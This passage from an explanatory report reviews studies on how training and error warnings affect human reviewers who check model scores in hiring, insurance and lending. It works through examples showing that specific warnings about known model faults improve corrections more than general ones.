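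Maistry also concludes that the training improved consistency even more than accuracy. But he gave a point for consistency when someone answered both questions in a linked pair correctly. Trained participants answered 74% of questions correctly, so they would get about 5.5 of 10 pairs right by chance. The actual average was 5.7. The consistency score therefore adds almost no information beyond the accuracy score and, unlike a noise audit, doesn't measure how much underwriters disagree with each other.

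The method could still suit referred cases. A lender could collect files such as the severance loan, record how experienced officers worked through them, and teach new reviewers to check when a gap in income ends. Maistry suggests extending the training to bank credit but notes that it would need its own cases and rules. A lender would also need to test separately how reviewers use a score, because the underwriters in his study had no model. Experienced reviewers may not use a score well, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on an AI that improved the average estimate.

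### Telling reviewers that the system makes mistakes

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested instructions about a system in a hiring task. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard that rated applicants. For each of two positions, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

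Everyone received basic information about the dashboard. One group also learned how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. The group that got the reminder had taken it in, since they were more likely to say they had checked the ratings out of a sense of responsibility (3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 in the group with only basic information). Both groups had also read that they needed to verify the ratings. A reason to expect errors may therefore motivate people more than a legal duty to look for them. A lender that only has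 reviewers sign a statement of responsibility should not assume they will read the file more closely.

The evidence that the warning improved decisions is weaker. People who spent longer on the detailed pages chose more of the right applicants (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but careful or capable participants might have done both anyway. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions behind that score asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked. More checking would therefore raise the score even if the choices were no better.

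The warning was also general and did not tell people which errors to expect. Whether a warning is specific matters most when errors are hard to spot. In the earlier example, the model gets 124 of the 200 referred water claims right. If a general warning leads a handler to reject 40 of the model's outputs without knowing which are wrong, the handler will on average correct about 15 mistakes and reverse about 25 right answers, which lowers the total correct to about 114.

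Suppose the insurer instead discovers that the model is wrong on 30 of the 40 claims from customers who raised their cover after a renovation. A handler who rejects the model's output on those claims corrects 30 mistakes and reverses ten right answers, so the number of correct decisions rises to 144. The handler could do better by reading those 40 files closely. For the severance loan, the equivalent would be to tell reviewers that the system records severance pay as zero income. The insurer or lender would have to update such instructions whenever the model changed, or reviewers would go on correcting faults that no longer existed.

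### How much of this applies to credit and insurance

Only the two hiring experiments involved people working with an AI's output, and only Maistry's involved insurance. None involved credit.

| Study | Participants | Output from an AI | Subject | When the test took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | People with firm views | No | Death penalty | During the task |
| Mussweiler and colleagues | People in the car trade | No | Used cars | During the task |
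| Morewedge and colleagues | Volunteers | No | General problems | Immediately and after eight or 12 weeks |
| Sellier and colleagues | Business students | No | Motor racing | Up to 52 days later |
| Maistry | Underwriters and students | No | Insurance | Immediately |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Mostly students | Yes | Hiring | Immediately |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Yes, simulated | Hiring | Immediately |

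The hiring experiments come closest to a referred case, but they tested brief instructions and a sorting exercise. Studies of the longer training covered only people working without a model. A lender that wants to know whether a course helps its reviewers could randomly assign half of them to take it and the other half to take an equally long course on something else. Several weeks later, it could add files with known outcomes to both groups' normal work without announcing a test. Some files should contain a wrong recommendation and others a right one, because if all the recommendations were wrong, a course that made reviewers suspicious of everything would look successful.
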